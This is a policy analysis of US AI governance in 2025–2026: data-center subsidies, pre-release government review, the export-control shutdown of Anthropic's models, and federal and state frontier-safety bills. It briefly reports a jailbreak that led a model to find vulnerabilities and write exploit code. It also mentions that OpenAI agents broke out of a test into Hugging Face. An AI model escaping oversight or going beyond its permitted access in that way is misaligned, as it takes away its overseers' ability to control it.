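New Jersey made the sharpest reversal. Its Senate approved the credit unanimously in 2024, then voted 35 to 4 two years later to cancel what was left. Virginia abandoned repeal even though 21 Democrats and seven Republicans in its Senate had voted for it. According to AP's *Virginia has a data center boon* (2026), Governor Abigail Spanberger's office was wary of "going back on Virginia's commitments" to companies that had already invested there. The chair of the Senate finance committee asked whether Spanberger would rather cut teachers' raises or childcare.

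The commitments protected the subsidy much as the design view predicts, though a promise protects a company better in a signed agreement than in the tax code alone. Virginia had promised the exemption through 2035, and companies had built data centers relying on that promise. Ohio's agreements are contracts, so legislators who want to change them talk about renegotiating them because they cannot simply repeal them. But Washington's change affected data centers that were already running, which now pay sales tax whenever they replace servers.

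One tax adviser called the opposition "a passing fad" that would be over in two years. Legislators will soon test that prediction. *Data Centers To Lose Out on Tax Breaks* (Robinson, 2026) reports that Washington's governor included repeal of the last exemption in his plans for the 2027–29 budget. *Virginia Adds Electricity Consumption Tax* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that some Virginia legislators have promised to try again as early as 2027.

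### Power bills and bailouts in Congress

In September 2026 the House passed the Ratepayer Protection Act by 417 votes to 3. The act would require state utility commissions to consider a rule making any data center that draws more than 100 megawatts pay the full extra cost of serving it (Financial Express, *Trump's 'next oil' boom targeted in new US bill*, 2026). Commissions could still reject the rule, so members of Congress could vote for lower electricity bills without forcing any company to pay more, which helps to explain the margin.

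The largest companies had already accepted the principle in March, when Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed a pledge to pay for the power plants and grid upgrades their data centers need. The pledge makes commercial sense if it calms local opposition. In Carnegie's model, even a doubling of electricity prices costs a developer $441 million, which is less than the cost of a one-year delay.

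Help with permits may also be worth more to the industry than money. In November 2026 the Senate passed a large permitting bill. Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer's *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout* attacks it as a "covert bailout", the law professor Cheryl Block's term for rescues that work through looser rules or tax relief instead of cash. The label is a stretch, since the bill would help many kinds of builders. Their point about hidden support is harder to dismiss, because faster approval is worth hundreds of millions of dollars to a developer and never appears in a budget.

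On October 29, House Democrats Greg Casar, Maxine Waters and 11 colleagues introduced a resolution urging the government not to rescue insolvent AI companies. It would rule out emergency lending and capital infusions and direct any help to workers and retirees, according to Townhall's *Adam Schiff Just Sent AI Companies a Pretty Harsh Message* (2026). Senator Adam Schiff planned a Senate version. The resolution cites the bank rescues that followed the 2008 crash and, according to Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Let History Repeat Itself'*, warns that an AI collapse could be as serious.

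The resolution against AI bailouts has some appeal on the right. Townhall's *Democrats Accidentally Made the Case for Capitalism on AI Bailouts* (2026) urges Republicans to support it because investors who expect a rescue take bigger risks. But the resolution would not be binding, and opposition to a rescue may weaken in a crisis, as it did in 2008. The House voted down the bank bailout that September, the stock market fell sharply, and the House passed a revised version four days later.

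### Why the chip subsidies fared better

The CHIPS Act survived President Trump's opposition, though its terms changed for at least one large recipient. In March 2025 he asked Congress to repeal it. Congress instead increased the chip tax credit that summer, and the administration kept most of the grants but converted Intel's into a government shareholding.

Both subsidies give large sums to a few companies, so the type of policy does not explain the difference. Jobs explain part of it, since a chip factory employs thousands of people, whereas even the largest data centers generally have fewer than 150 permanent workers. Seventeen Republican senators voted for the CHIPS Act, partly because they worried about depending on Taiwan for chips. State legislators have no comparable argument for putting a data center in Ohio rather than Indiana.

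Who pays probably matters more. The federal government can borrow, so a grant to a chip maker does not visibly take money from anything else. States generally have to balance their budgets, which is why Virginia's senators could weigh the exemption against teachers' pay. Chip factories, like data centers, use a lot of power and water, but there are so few of them that most Americans never have one proposed nearby.

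The design of the CHIPS Act also helped its subsidies survive. Its grants came from a fixed sum, and the Biden administration signed contracts for most of it before leaving office. The act's tax credit has no such limit and still survived, so a fixed budget cannot be the whole explanation. The credit also hasn't faced the kind of public attention that turned voters against data centers. Companies could claim it only for factories whose construction began by the end of 2026, so extending it to later factories required another vote in Congress.

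## Licensing and government review before release

Licensing for frontier AI met opposition as soon as anyone proposed it, whereas compute subsidies passed easily and met opposition later. Congress has never enacted a licensing requirement, yet in the summer of 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both waited for the government's agreement before making their newest models generally available.

### The proposals of 2023

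In May 2023 Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI systems above a certain level of capability and revoke the licences of developers that broke safety rules. The same month, Microsoft published a plan to require licences for both the most capable models and the data centers that run them. In September Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed an independent body to license companies that develop advanced general-purpose models. *Frontier AI Regulation*, a July 2023 paper by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, discussed requiring a licence to release a model or even to train one. Some of its authors worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft.

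The case for licensing is that the government can review a model before it does harm. Courts and fines come after the harm, which works when the company can pay for the damage and withdraw the product. This approach works badly if a model helps someone make a pathogen. It also fails when a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, because nobody can recall copies that thousands of people have downloaded.

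IBM's Christina Montgomery, who testified beside Altman, wanted to regulate risky uses of AI rather than the models themselves. None of the proposals became law. President Biden's October 2023 order required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests, but not to get permission before release. By May 2025 Altman had reversed his position and told another Senate committee that requiring approval before release would be disastrous for American leadership in AI.

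### Whether licences protect incumbents

Andreessen Horowitz was responding to ideas like these when it warned of a "government-protected cartel." A licence can favor established companies through the cost of testing, as in Yandle's theory, and through delay. If a licensing office takes 90 days to test a model, a start-up that spends $10 million a month and has $60 million in the bank uses up half its money while it waits. An established developer keeps earning from the models it already sells. Microsoft's plan would also have favored Microsoft because it owns many of the data centers that could have qualified for a licence.

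Supporters reply that a licence need not apply to small companies. Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, makes this argument for the FRONTIER Act, a 2026 House bill, saying it covers only "the handful of companies developing the most powerful frontier AI models" (Rep. Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, 2026). The bill's audit duties start at $1 billion of spending on AI development over three years, and a company that spends that much can afford an auditor.

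Size thresholds protect start-ups only until they grow large enough to threaten the leaders. The bill lets an official at the Commerce Department raise its thresholds as costs change, but not lower them. That helps growing companies, but it also lets an official who dislikes the law exempt developers from it without a vote in Congress.

Anthropic has continued to face this suspicion in 2026. In June its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory tests covering cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted new accusations that the company wanted strict rules to "lock in its own dominance". Two days after the article appeared, the government shut down Anthropic's best models.

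### The order of June 2

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which sets out a voluntary review process. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model", which the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides using a classified test of hacking ability. The developer can then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", whom the government helps to choose. These partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, get early access so that they can fix weaknesses in their own systems.

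A draft from May allowed the government 90 days for the review, and some companies had pushed for 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

The 30 days end when trusted partners, rather than the public, get the model. The order sets no limit on how long access may remain restricted to those partners, so a developer that follows the process cannot count on a general release by any particular date.

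The order also states that nothing in the section on frontier models authorizes a mandatory licence or preclearance. The disclaimer applies only to that section, and another clause preserves the powers that agencies already have under other laws. A further clause, standard in executive orders, prevents anyone from suing to enforce the order, so a company that thought the government was imposing a licence anyway could not rely on the disclaimer in court.

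### The June shutdown

On June 9 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected organizations for defending computer systems.

On June 12 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an export-control directive barring access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. Export law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States as an export. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. A note by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls the directive the first known use of export-control powers of this kind.

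The directive did not explain the danger in detail, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company later learned that researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. Their prompts led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested could write the same code. Anthropic had an interest in calling the problem minor, but anyone with access to those models could check its comparison.

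Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. On June 26 the government approved Mythos 5 for some US organizations, and on June 30 it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 was available again on July 1, 19 days after the shutdown.

For 18 days, Anthropic needed a licence, in the ordinary legal sense, before any foreigner could use Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then wrote to the company that a licence was "no longer required" to export the models, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). He also wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", as Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment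 of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports.

### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 on June 26, while Anthropic's models were still under the controls. It limited the release to a small group of partners and gave the government their names. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government had asked for the restriction. Altman called it "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned to open the model to everyone. On July 8 the administration agreed to a broad launch.

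The White House finished its framework for these reviews by the early August deadline but did not publish it. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would learn the details. Officials had shared a draft and received the companies' edits, but did not let anyone scan or photograph the final version when they presented it, according to Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026).

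Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that the framework exempts open models and covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks, but that it does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". In 2023, critics had feared that licensing would burden open models most, but this version instead burdens the companies that sell the most advanced closed models.

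Smaller developers still objected. A company outside the meetings cannot tell whether its next model will need a review. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reports that critics worry the government may be quietly deciding who gets a head start. So incumbents may benefit even from a review that slows them down, because they know rules that their rivals don't.

Outsiders have tried to get the text. Five Democratic senators asked the administration which standards it uses to restrict a model, according to Sen. Warner's office (2026). The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on August 7, according to its *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026). Officials did not speed up the request, and by September 1 the group had gone to court. In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed unknowns about the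 framework.

### Why critics call it licensing

Critics from different political camps use almost the same words. The Foundation for American Innovation, a right-of-center think tank, published *What Should Be Done* (2026) on the day OpenAI limited GPT-5.6. It describes the order as a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime" and complains that nobody, including the administration, knows what a developer must do to pass. The progressive Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), agrees on the description but worries more about abuse, such as officials giving one party's national committee early access to a new model before an election and refusing the other. The Center also points out that the Defense Department was already in a legal fight with Anthropic when Commerce acted. It accepts that the action may have been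 legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

The administration presents the order as a cybersecurity measure, and the White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), emphasizes protecting critical infrastructure and government systems. The administration also says that the framework is voluntary. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) partly supports that claim on legal grounds. An executive order cannot create a new licensing requirement on its own, so a developer may refuse to take part.

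In practice, a developer that refuses would be releasing its model while watched by a department that shut off a rival's product in one evening. Cooperating does not guarantee protection either. Anthropic worked with the government for weeks to test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, and it received the directive three days after the launch.

The OpenAI case is weaker evidence. OpenAI had already been discussing its plans with the government and might have accepted a short delay even without Anthropic's example. It also got permission for a full release within two weeks. Nobody has yet refused a request, so the government's response to a refusal is unknown.

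De Mooy thinks a security review before release is reasonable but objects to the lack of procedure. The government could publish the abilities that trigger a review and keep the tests secret. Export rules already do this for encryption, where companies can look up the key length that makes a product subject to export controls. She also wants written reasons, a right of appeal and a fixed period after which the developer may release the model unless the government invokes a specific law. Roughly 100 organizations have early access to restricted models, and the government has not published how it chose them.

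In late September the administration added a second voluntary scheme. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which promises independent audits and internal controls. At a meeting on December 3, the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of 2026 and to set minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027, according to *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (CNA, 2026). *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) calls the commitment "in many ways a positive step". Londono writes for the libertarian Cato Institute, which would normally oppose a licence.

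### How the two bills would check developers

Two proposals in Congress would give the government legal power to stop a model, but neither would require developers to get approval for each release.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (2026), H.R. 9925, on July 23 with two more members from each party. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and adds duties as a developer grows:

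- Every frontier developer publishes a report on a new model before or when it releases the model, and tells the government about serious safety incidents within 72 hours.
- A large developer has more than $50 million in revenue and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development, both over three years. It also publishes a plan for managing catastrophic risks, hires an auditor every year to check that it follows the plan, and registers with the Commerce Department.
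- A very large developer has more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period. It also hires a verifier licensed by the government, which judges whether the plan itself is good enough.

A developer could pass the yearly audit by following a weak plan. The verifier instead assesses whether the expected benefits of the developer's models outweigh their catastrophic risks, and reports to the government at least every six months. It can lose its licence if models it approved turn out to be unsafe, unless it warned the developer and recommended adequate fixes. That threat gives it a reason to be strict with the company that pays it. The bill also protects verifiers from most lawsuits.

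The registration requirement is the closest the bill comes to licensing developers. A large developer must have a current filing and pay a fee to develop or operate a frontier model, but the department cannot reject a complete filing because it objects to the model. The bill does license the inspectors who examine these companies.

Anthropic's draft AI safety bill became public on October 16, when Politico described it. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, developers would test their models, publish the findings and pay independent evaluators, who would register with the Commerce Department but would not need a licence. Anthropic based the draft on its Advanced AI Framework (Anthropic 2026), published in June.

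### How they would stop a model

Under both bills, the threshold for government action is an imminent risk that a model will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The bills differ on who gives the order and how much the government must prove. The table draws on the text of the FRONTIER Act and on reports of the draft, including comments by lawyers and advocates collected in the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter (2026).

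| Question | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who orders a halt? | The Commerce Secretary | A federal judge in Washington, at Commerce's request |
| What must the government show? | A preliminary determination at first, then a written finding with reasons | That the risk is imminent and, according to one critic, that no alternative would prevent it |
| Does the developer's loss count? | The bill does not list it as a factor | The judge must consider it, according to the same critic |
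| When does a court get involved? | After the final order | Before any halt |
| Does a halt reach use inside the company? | Yes | Yes |
| Who checks the developer? | Auditors, and licensed verifiers for the largest | Registered evaluators without a licence |
| How much can officials add by rule? | A great deal | Very little |

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary would normally warn the developer first and give it a chance to fix the problem. If the danger were too urgent for that, the Secretary could issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days. The developer would have 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary would have 30 days to decide. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after making a new finding. Breaking an order would cost up to $10 million a day, and deliberate violators could go to prison for up to 10 years.

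A court could not review the provisional order, except on constitutional grounds, until the Secretary issued a final one. If the Secretary let the provisional order lapse after 45 days, a developer might lose access to its own product for more than twice as long as Anthropic did, without a judge ever ruling on whether the order was justified. The Secretary could not issue another provisional order on the same facts.

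Under Anthropic's draft, a judge would rule first. Judges can issue temporary orders within hours in an emergency, but one who doubted the evidence could leave a dangerous model running while the parties argued.

### Who backs each bill

Obernolte and Trahan present the FRONTIER Act as a single national standard that protects the public without slowing innovation. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, called it "not perfect" but wanted something that could pass in the current Congress. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a sympathetic essay, describes the bill as the core of a broader June draft, without the workforce and research sections that had been included to win votes. That draft had already lost some conservatives. Representative Chip Roy of Texas called the draft's override of state law a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan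 AI regulation bill*.

Other critics think the FRONTIER Act would be hard to carry out. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the bill would require one under secretary to write the rules, license the verifiers, run the registry and review incident reports, but does little to set up an office for this work. The bill was still waiting in two House committees in early September, according to the bill tracker LegiScan (2026). Meanwhile, Republican Senators Ted Cruz and John Thune and Democrat Amy Klobuchar were preparing a Senate bill on biological and nuclear threats, and Bernie Sanders planned one to ban superintelligence, according to Semafor.

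Safety advocates, who are usually Anthropic's allies, received its draft less warmly. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode thought it would make a halt harder to obtain than under existing law. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it a "pretty reasonable" bill but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, mainly because it gives officials less power to write rules and to halt a model in an emergency. He later added that evaluators should need a licence, because companies would choose them and they would compete to offer the cheapest and least troublesome review.

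Bullock also gave the best argument for the draft. Emergency powers and broad rulemaking are the parts of the FRONTIER Act that a president could most easily turn against a company he dislikes, so even someone who takes catastrophic risk seriously might weaken them if they did not trust the executive branch. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, defends the draft on similar grounds. In comments that Mowshowitz reprinted, Cimino promised revisions and argued that the power to halt a model needs protection against abuse, but that the standard of proof must not be so high that nobody can use the power.

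Mowshowitz replies that frontier AI can cause irreversible damage, so the government must be able to stop a model first and argue afterwards. He suspects that Anthropic is protecting its business. The journalist Kelsey Piper similarly concluded that the company most fears officials who can stop it at short notice. The June shutdown gave Anthropic good reason for this fear, but that does not make its draft right for a model that really is dangerous.

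Mowshowitz also thinks the shared threshold is too high. In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a test and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In his view this would not have met the threshold, because nobody died and the damage fell far short of $1 billion. Both bills concern the risk of such harm, though, so a government lawyer could argue that the attack revealed such a risk. Under the FRONTIER Act, the loss of control would at least have triggered a report. The Amazon jailbreak of Fable 5 would have been a much harder case for the government to make under either bill.

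### Discretion without a statute

Industry's advantage in blocking bills did not help it in June, because the Commerce Department acted by letter, which requires no committee hearing or 60 Senate votes. The companies learned the letter's contents when it arrived. The type view explains why Congress did not pass a licence, but it explains little about a president who can act without Congress.

A later president could quickly end the voluntary framework by revoking the order or no longer asking for reviews, and few people would lose anything concrete. There are no licensed verifiers whose business depends on it and no customers whose contracts require a certificate. Since the framework is secret, the public might not notice. De Mooy fears instead that the informal process will become permanent because officials find it convenient. That is possible, particularly if developers come to value telling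 customers that a model passed a government review.

The power behind the June shutdown is more durable than the framework because it comes from export-control statutes that Congress passed for other purposes, so revoking Executive Order 14409 would leave it in place. Commerce also uses this power to license exports of advanced chips. No court has ruled on whether it covers a model that people use over the internet, because Anthropic complied instead of suing. Until one does, each new president will inherit the power and the precedent, and may use them more or less harshly or against a different company.

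The FRONTIER Act would limit this discretion less than its sponsors' summary suggests. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office describes the emergency order as the only way a federal official could restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. An official who gave a different reason, such as a jailbreak that exposed a few software flaws, could still argue that the ordinary export rules applied. The bill's deadlines and hearings would then not protect the developer, even though the danger was smaller. Anthropic's draft may have the same gap. CNA reports that the draft would bar every other agency from suspending a model, but Cimino says it would leave export controls alone.

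## State frontier AI laws and the fight over federal preemption

Congress has not passed a safety law for frontier AI, but California, New York and Illinois have. State senator Scott Wiener wrote two such bills in California. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first, Senate Bill 1047, in September 2024 and signed the second, Senate Bill 53, a year later. Both bills were regulatory in Lowi's sense and put their costs on the same few companies, so they are the closest thing to a controlled comparison of two designs.

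### What the two California bills required

SB 1047 would have required developers to take precautions against catastrophic harm before they began training a model. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), would also have prohibited releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of causing or enabling a critical harm, such as mass casualties or a $500 million cyberattack on critical infrastructure. SB 53 mostly requires developers to publish their own safety plans and follow them.

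| Question | SB 1047, vetoed | SB 53, signed |
|---|---|---|
| Which models are covered? | More than 10^26 operations and over $100 million in training compute | More than 10^26 operations, with heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue |
| Is releasing a dangerous model illegal? | Yes, if the risk is unreasonable | No |
| Must the developer be able to shut the model down? | Yes, before training starts | No |
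| Are there outside audits? | Every year from 2026 | No |
| How soon must developers report incidents? | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent threat |
| Must cloud companies check their customers? | Yes, if a customer buys enough compute to train a covered model | No |
| Is there a new oversight body? | A nine-member Board of Frontier Models | No |
| What is the largest fine? | 10 percent of the cost of the training compute, then 30 percent | $1 million per violation |

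SB 1047 would have allowed much larger fines than SB 53. A developer that spent $500 million on compute for a model and then violated SB 1047 in a way that caused harm could have been fined up to $50 million for a first violation, 50 times the maximum for one violation of SB 53.

SB 53 also lost provisions before it reached Newsom. In July 2025 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) described amendments that would require yearly outside audits from 2030. Legislators later removed the audits and moved incident reports from the attorney general to the Office of Emergency Services, as the versions collected in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) show. The July version also let the attorney general change which developers the law covered, whereas the final version only lets a state department recommend changes.

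### Who changed sides

Three advocacy groups, including the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, sponsored SB 1047. In *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024), two of the world's most cited AI researchers and two other professors called the bill the "bare minimum" and stressed that it had no licensing regime.

Google, Meta and OpenAI objected, and OpenAI argued that the federal government should regulate AI instead, according to ThePrint. The start-up investors Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz campaigned hardest. Y Combinator promoted the idea that developers could go to jail for failing to foresee misuse. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* points out that the crime in question is perjury, which requires knowingly making a false statement.

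Wiener amended the bill in August 2024 to win over some of these critics. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, by Calvin, lists the changes from a sponsor's point of view. Wiener removed the perjury penalty and a planned regulator called the Frontier Model Division, and he limited most fines to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat. Developers would have to take "reasonable care", a familiar standard in injury law, instead of providing the "reasonable assurance" required in earlier drafts. To address the concerns of people who build on open models, the amended bill placed no duties on anyone who spent less than $10 million fine-tuning an existing model.

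The amendments improved Anthropic's view of the bill, which it had offered to support only if Wiener changed it. The company's main worry had been that a regulator would write detailed rules and punish developers before any harm had occurred, while the science was still unsettled. In a letter to Newsom, Anthropic (2024) wrote that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs" but that it was "not certain of this".

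Most other opponents did not change their position. The California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024) argued that no amendment could fix the bill, because developers would still be liable for dangerous models that strangers built from theirs. It compared this to blaming an engine designer for every vehicle later built with the engine. House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged the improvements but still saw "substantial problems". CalMatters (2024) reported that Meta repeated its opposition after the bill passed.

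SB 53 dropped the liability rules, the shutdown requirement and the customer checks, which had drawn most of the Chamber of Commerce's complaints. The California Senate Rules Committee's floor analysis, *SB 53* (2025), still lists the Chamber and several technology trade groups as opponents. In the same analysis, another trade group, the Chamber of Progress, argued that the definition of catastrophic risk was vague and that published safety reports could help attackers. Anthropic endorsed the bill this time.

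Legislators hardly changed their votes either. The final Senate vote was 29 to 9 for SB 1047, according to Senator Scott Wiener's office, and 29 to 8 for SB 53, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). The Senate had earlier passed SB 53 by 37 to 0, before the Assembly added the bill's transparency rules. The milder design therefore won over Anthropic and the governor but few others. The governor's change of mind decided the outcome because he could veto the bill.

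### What else changed between 2024 and 2025

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom mainly objected that the bill selected models by size and cost, when smaller models could be just as dangerous. SB 53 doesn't resolve that objection, because its compute and revenue thresholds make it apply in full to even fewer developers.

Newsom's other complaint about SB 1047 was that it lacked a basis in evidence, so he convened a group of experts. Their June 2025 report recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protections. Wiener based SB 53 on the report, so in signing it Newsom accepted advice he had commissioned.

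In 2024, Newsom could point to forthcoming guidance from the federal AI Safety Institute, which business groups cited as a reason to wait. President Trump then repealed Biden's AI order on his first day back in office. Newsom's veto message had said that a California-only approach might be justified, "especially absent federal action by Congress". Anthropic used a similar argument when it endorsed SB 53, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law*.

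The comparison therefore cannot separate the effects of the bills' design from those of the circumstances. Newsom might have signed a bill closer to SB 1047 in 2025, or vetoed SB 53 in 2024. But the main trade groups opposed both bills and lost the second time, which is evidence against a simple version of the view that industry strength decides whether bills become law.

The cuts may also make SB 53 less durable. SB 1047 would have created a board and work for paid auditors, and both would have had a reason to defend it. Like version B of the hypothetical Model Audit Act, SB 53 has companies report on themselves, so nobody would lose much income if California repealed it.

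### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, written by Alex Bores and state senator Andrew Gounardes, in June 2025. Like SB 1047, that version prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes before signing it in December. The changes removed the release ban, cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million, and brought much of the text in line with SB 53. New York kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and added an oversight office in its Department of Financial Services.

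Illinois has Senate Bill 315, which Rep. Trahan's office groups with the California and New York laws as a closely related frontier safety statute.

The legislatures of California and New York each passed a ban on releasing dangerous models, but neither governor let the ban become law. Developers who lose a vote in the legislature can still try to persuade the governor, and a governor who worries about driving companies away may be easier to persuade than a majority of legislators.

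### The moratorium, the defense bill and the executive order

Senator Ted Cruz led the first attempt to override state AI laws, a ten-year moratorium that Republicans placed in a 2025 budget reconciliation bill. The bill needed only a simple majority in the Senate rather than 60 votes, but Republicans could not find one for the moratorium. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had agreed with Cruz on a shorter version that exempted some child-safety laws, but she abandoned the deal and proposed removing the moratorium. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it on July 1. Cruz himself voted for removal once the moratorium had clearly lost, so the count overstates how many senators opposed the idea.

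Supporters of preemption tried again with the defense bill, which attracts unrelated proposals because Congress passes it every year. That attempt also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Congress passed the bill in December without the provision.

President Trump then signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. A president cannot cancel a state law by order, so the order directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to list the "onerous" ones. States with such laws could lose broadband funds meant for purposes other than building networks. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) reports that Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, argued that an executive order "can't block states", and that Steve Bannon called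 the order unenforceable. Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, promised to leave child-safety laws alone, but the critics continued to object.

The order achieved little in its first six months. The Commerce Department was late with its list, and by June 2026 the push had stalled, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Colorado's attorney general threatened to sue, and attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia, two of them Republicans, opposed a related effort at the Federal Communications Commission.

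States kept passing AI laws after Trump signed his order. Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week later. In May 2026 the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI law, but he signed it. The order may have discouraged some legislators from proposing bills, but that effect would be hard to measure.

### From a ceiling to a floor

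On March 20, 2026, the White House published a framework asking Congress for a national standard. The standard would override state laws that "impose undue burdens" but spare general laws that protect children and consumers, local zoning, and rules on a state's own use of AI. The framework also opposed creating a new federal body to regulate AI broadly. *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation* (Lennett, 2026) describes a companion bill from Senator Blackburn that combined preemption with protections for children, creators and conservative speech. Blackburn, who had removed the moratorium, was now willing to override state laws in exchange for protections she favored.

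Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed a different exchange on June 4 in a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. For three years, it would freeze state laws on how developers build AI models but leave most laws on how people use them in place. In return, the largest developers would have to publish safety plans and pay for outside audits every six months. The freeze would cover the three frontier safety laws as well as a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data.

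Two technology trade groups supported the draft, while the AFL-CIO, the largest US union federation, and consumer groups such as Public Citizen opposed its preemption of state laws (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). The chairs of a House Democratic commission on AI said the draft could not even serve as a starting point for talks.

*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the sponsors split the draft into 11 bills and narrowed the preemption when they introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. The act would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits, and incident reports. It would preserve state rules on the use of AI and state laws protecting minors.

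Then Democrats won both houses of Congress. On November 19 Trahan released a summary that changed the federal act from a ceiling to a floor, so stricter state laws would not be preempted. Obernolte had not agreed to the change, and Trahan may proceed without him, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

If federal law set only a floor, New York could require an incident report within 24 hours even if the federal deadline were 72 hours. The rewrite is more likely to pass the new House than the Senate, where Democrats will hold 56 seats and need four Republicans to overcome a filibuster. It would then need the signature of a president who has asked for the opposite.

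### Why the opponents of preemption kept winning

Preemption resembles Wilson's client politics in that it gives a few developers a large benefit while part of the burden falls on a scattered public. But it also takes away power that governors, attorneys general and state legislators use every day. These officials have staff, lawyers and access to Congress, and they do not face Olson's problem of getting people to pay for lobbying. Many are Republicans, so a Republican senator who votes for preemption may hear complaints from their own state's government.

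Among the other opponents, populists such as Bannon distrust large technology companies, child-safety groups want to keep laws on chatbots and social media, Democrats generally want more regulation, and unions want states to be able to protect workers from automation. Like the opponents of data centers, these groups can block a measure without agreeing on what should replace it.

Supporters of preemption can try to win over one group at a time, as they did with the exemptions for children. But Transformer's *A deal not worth making* argued in October 2025 that each new exemption for Democrats is likely to lose Republican votes. Each exemption also makes preemption less valuable to the companies that want it.

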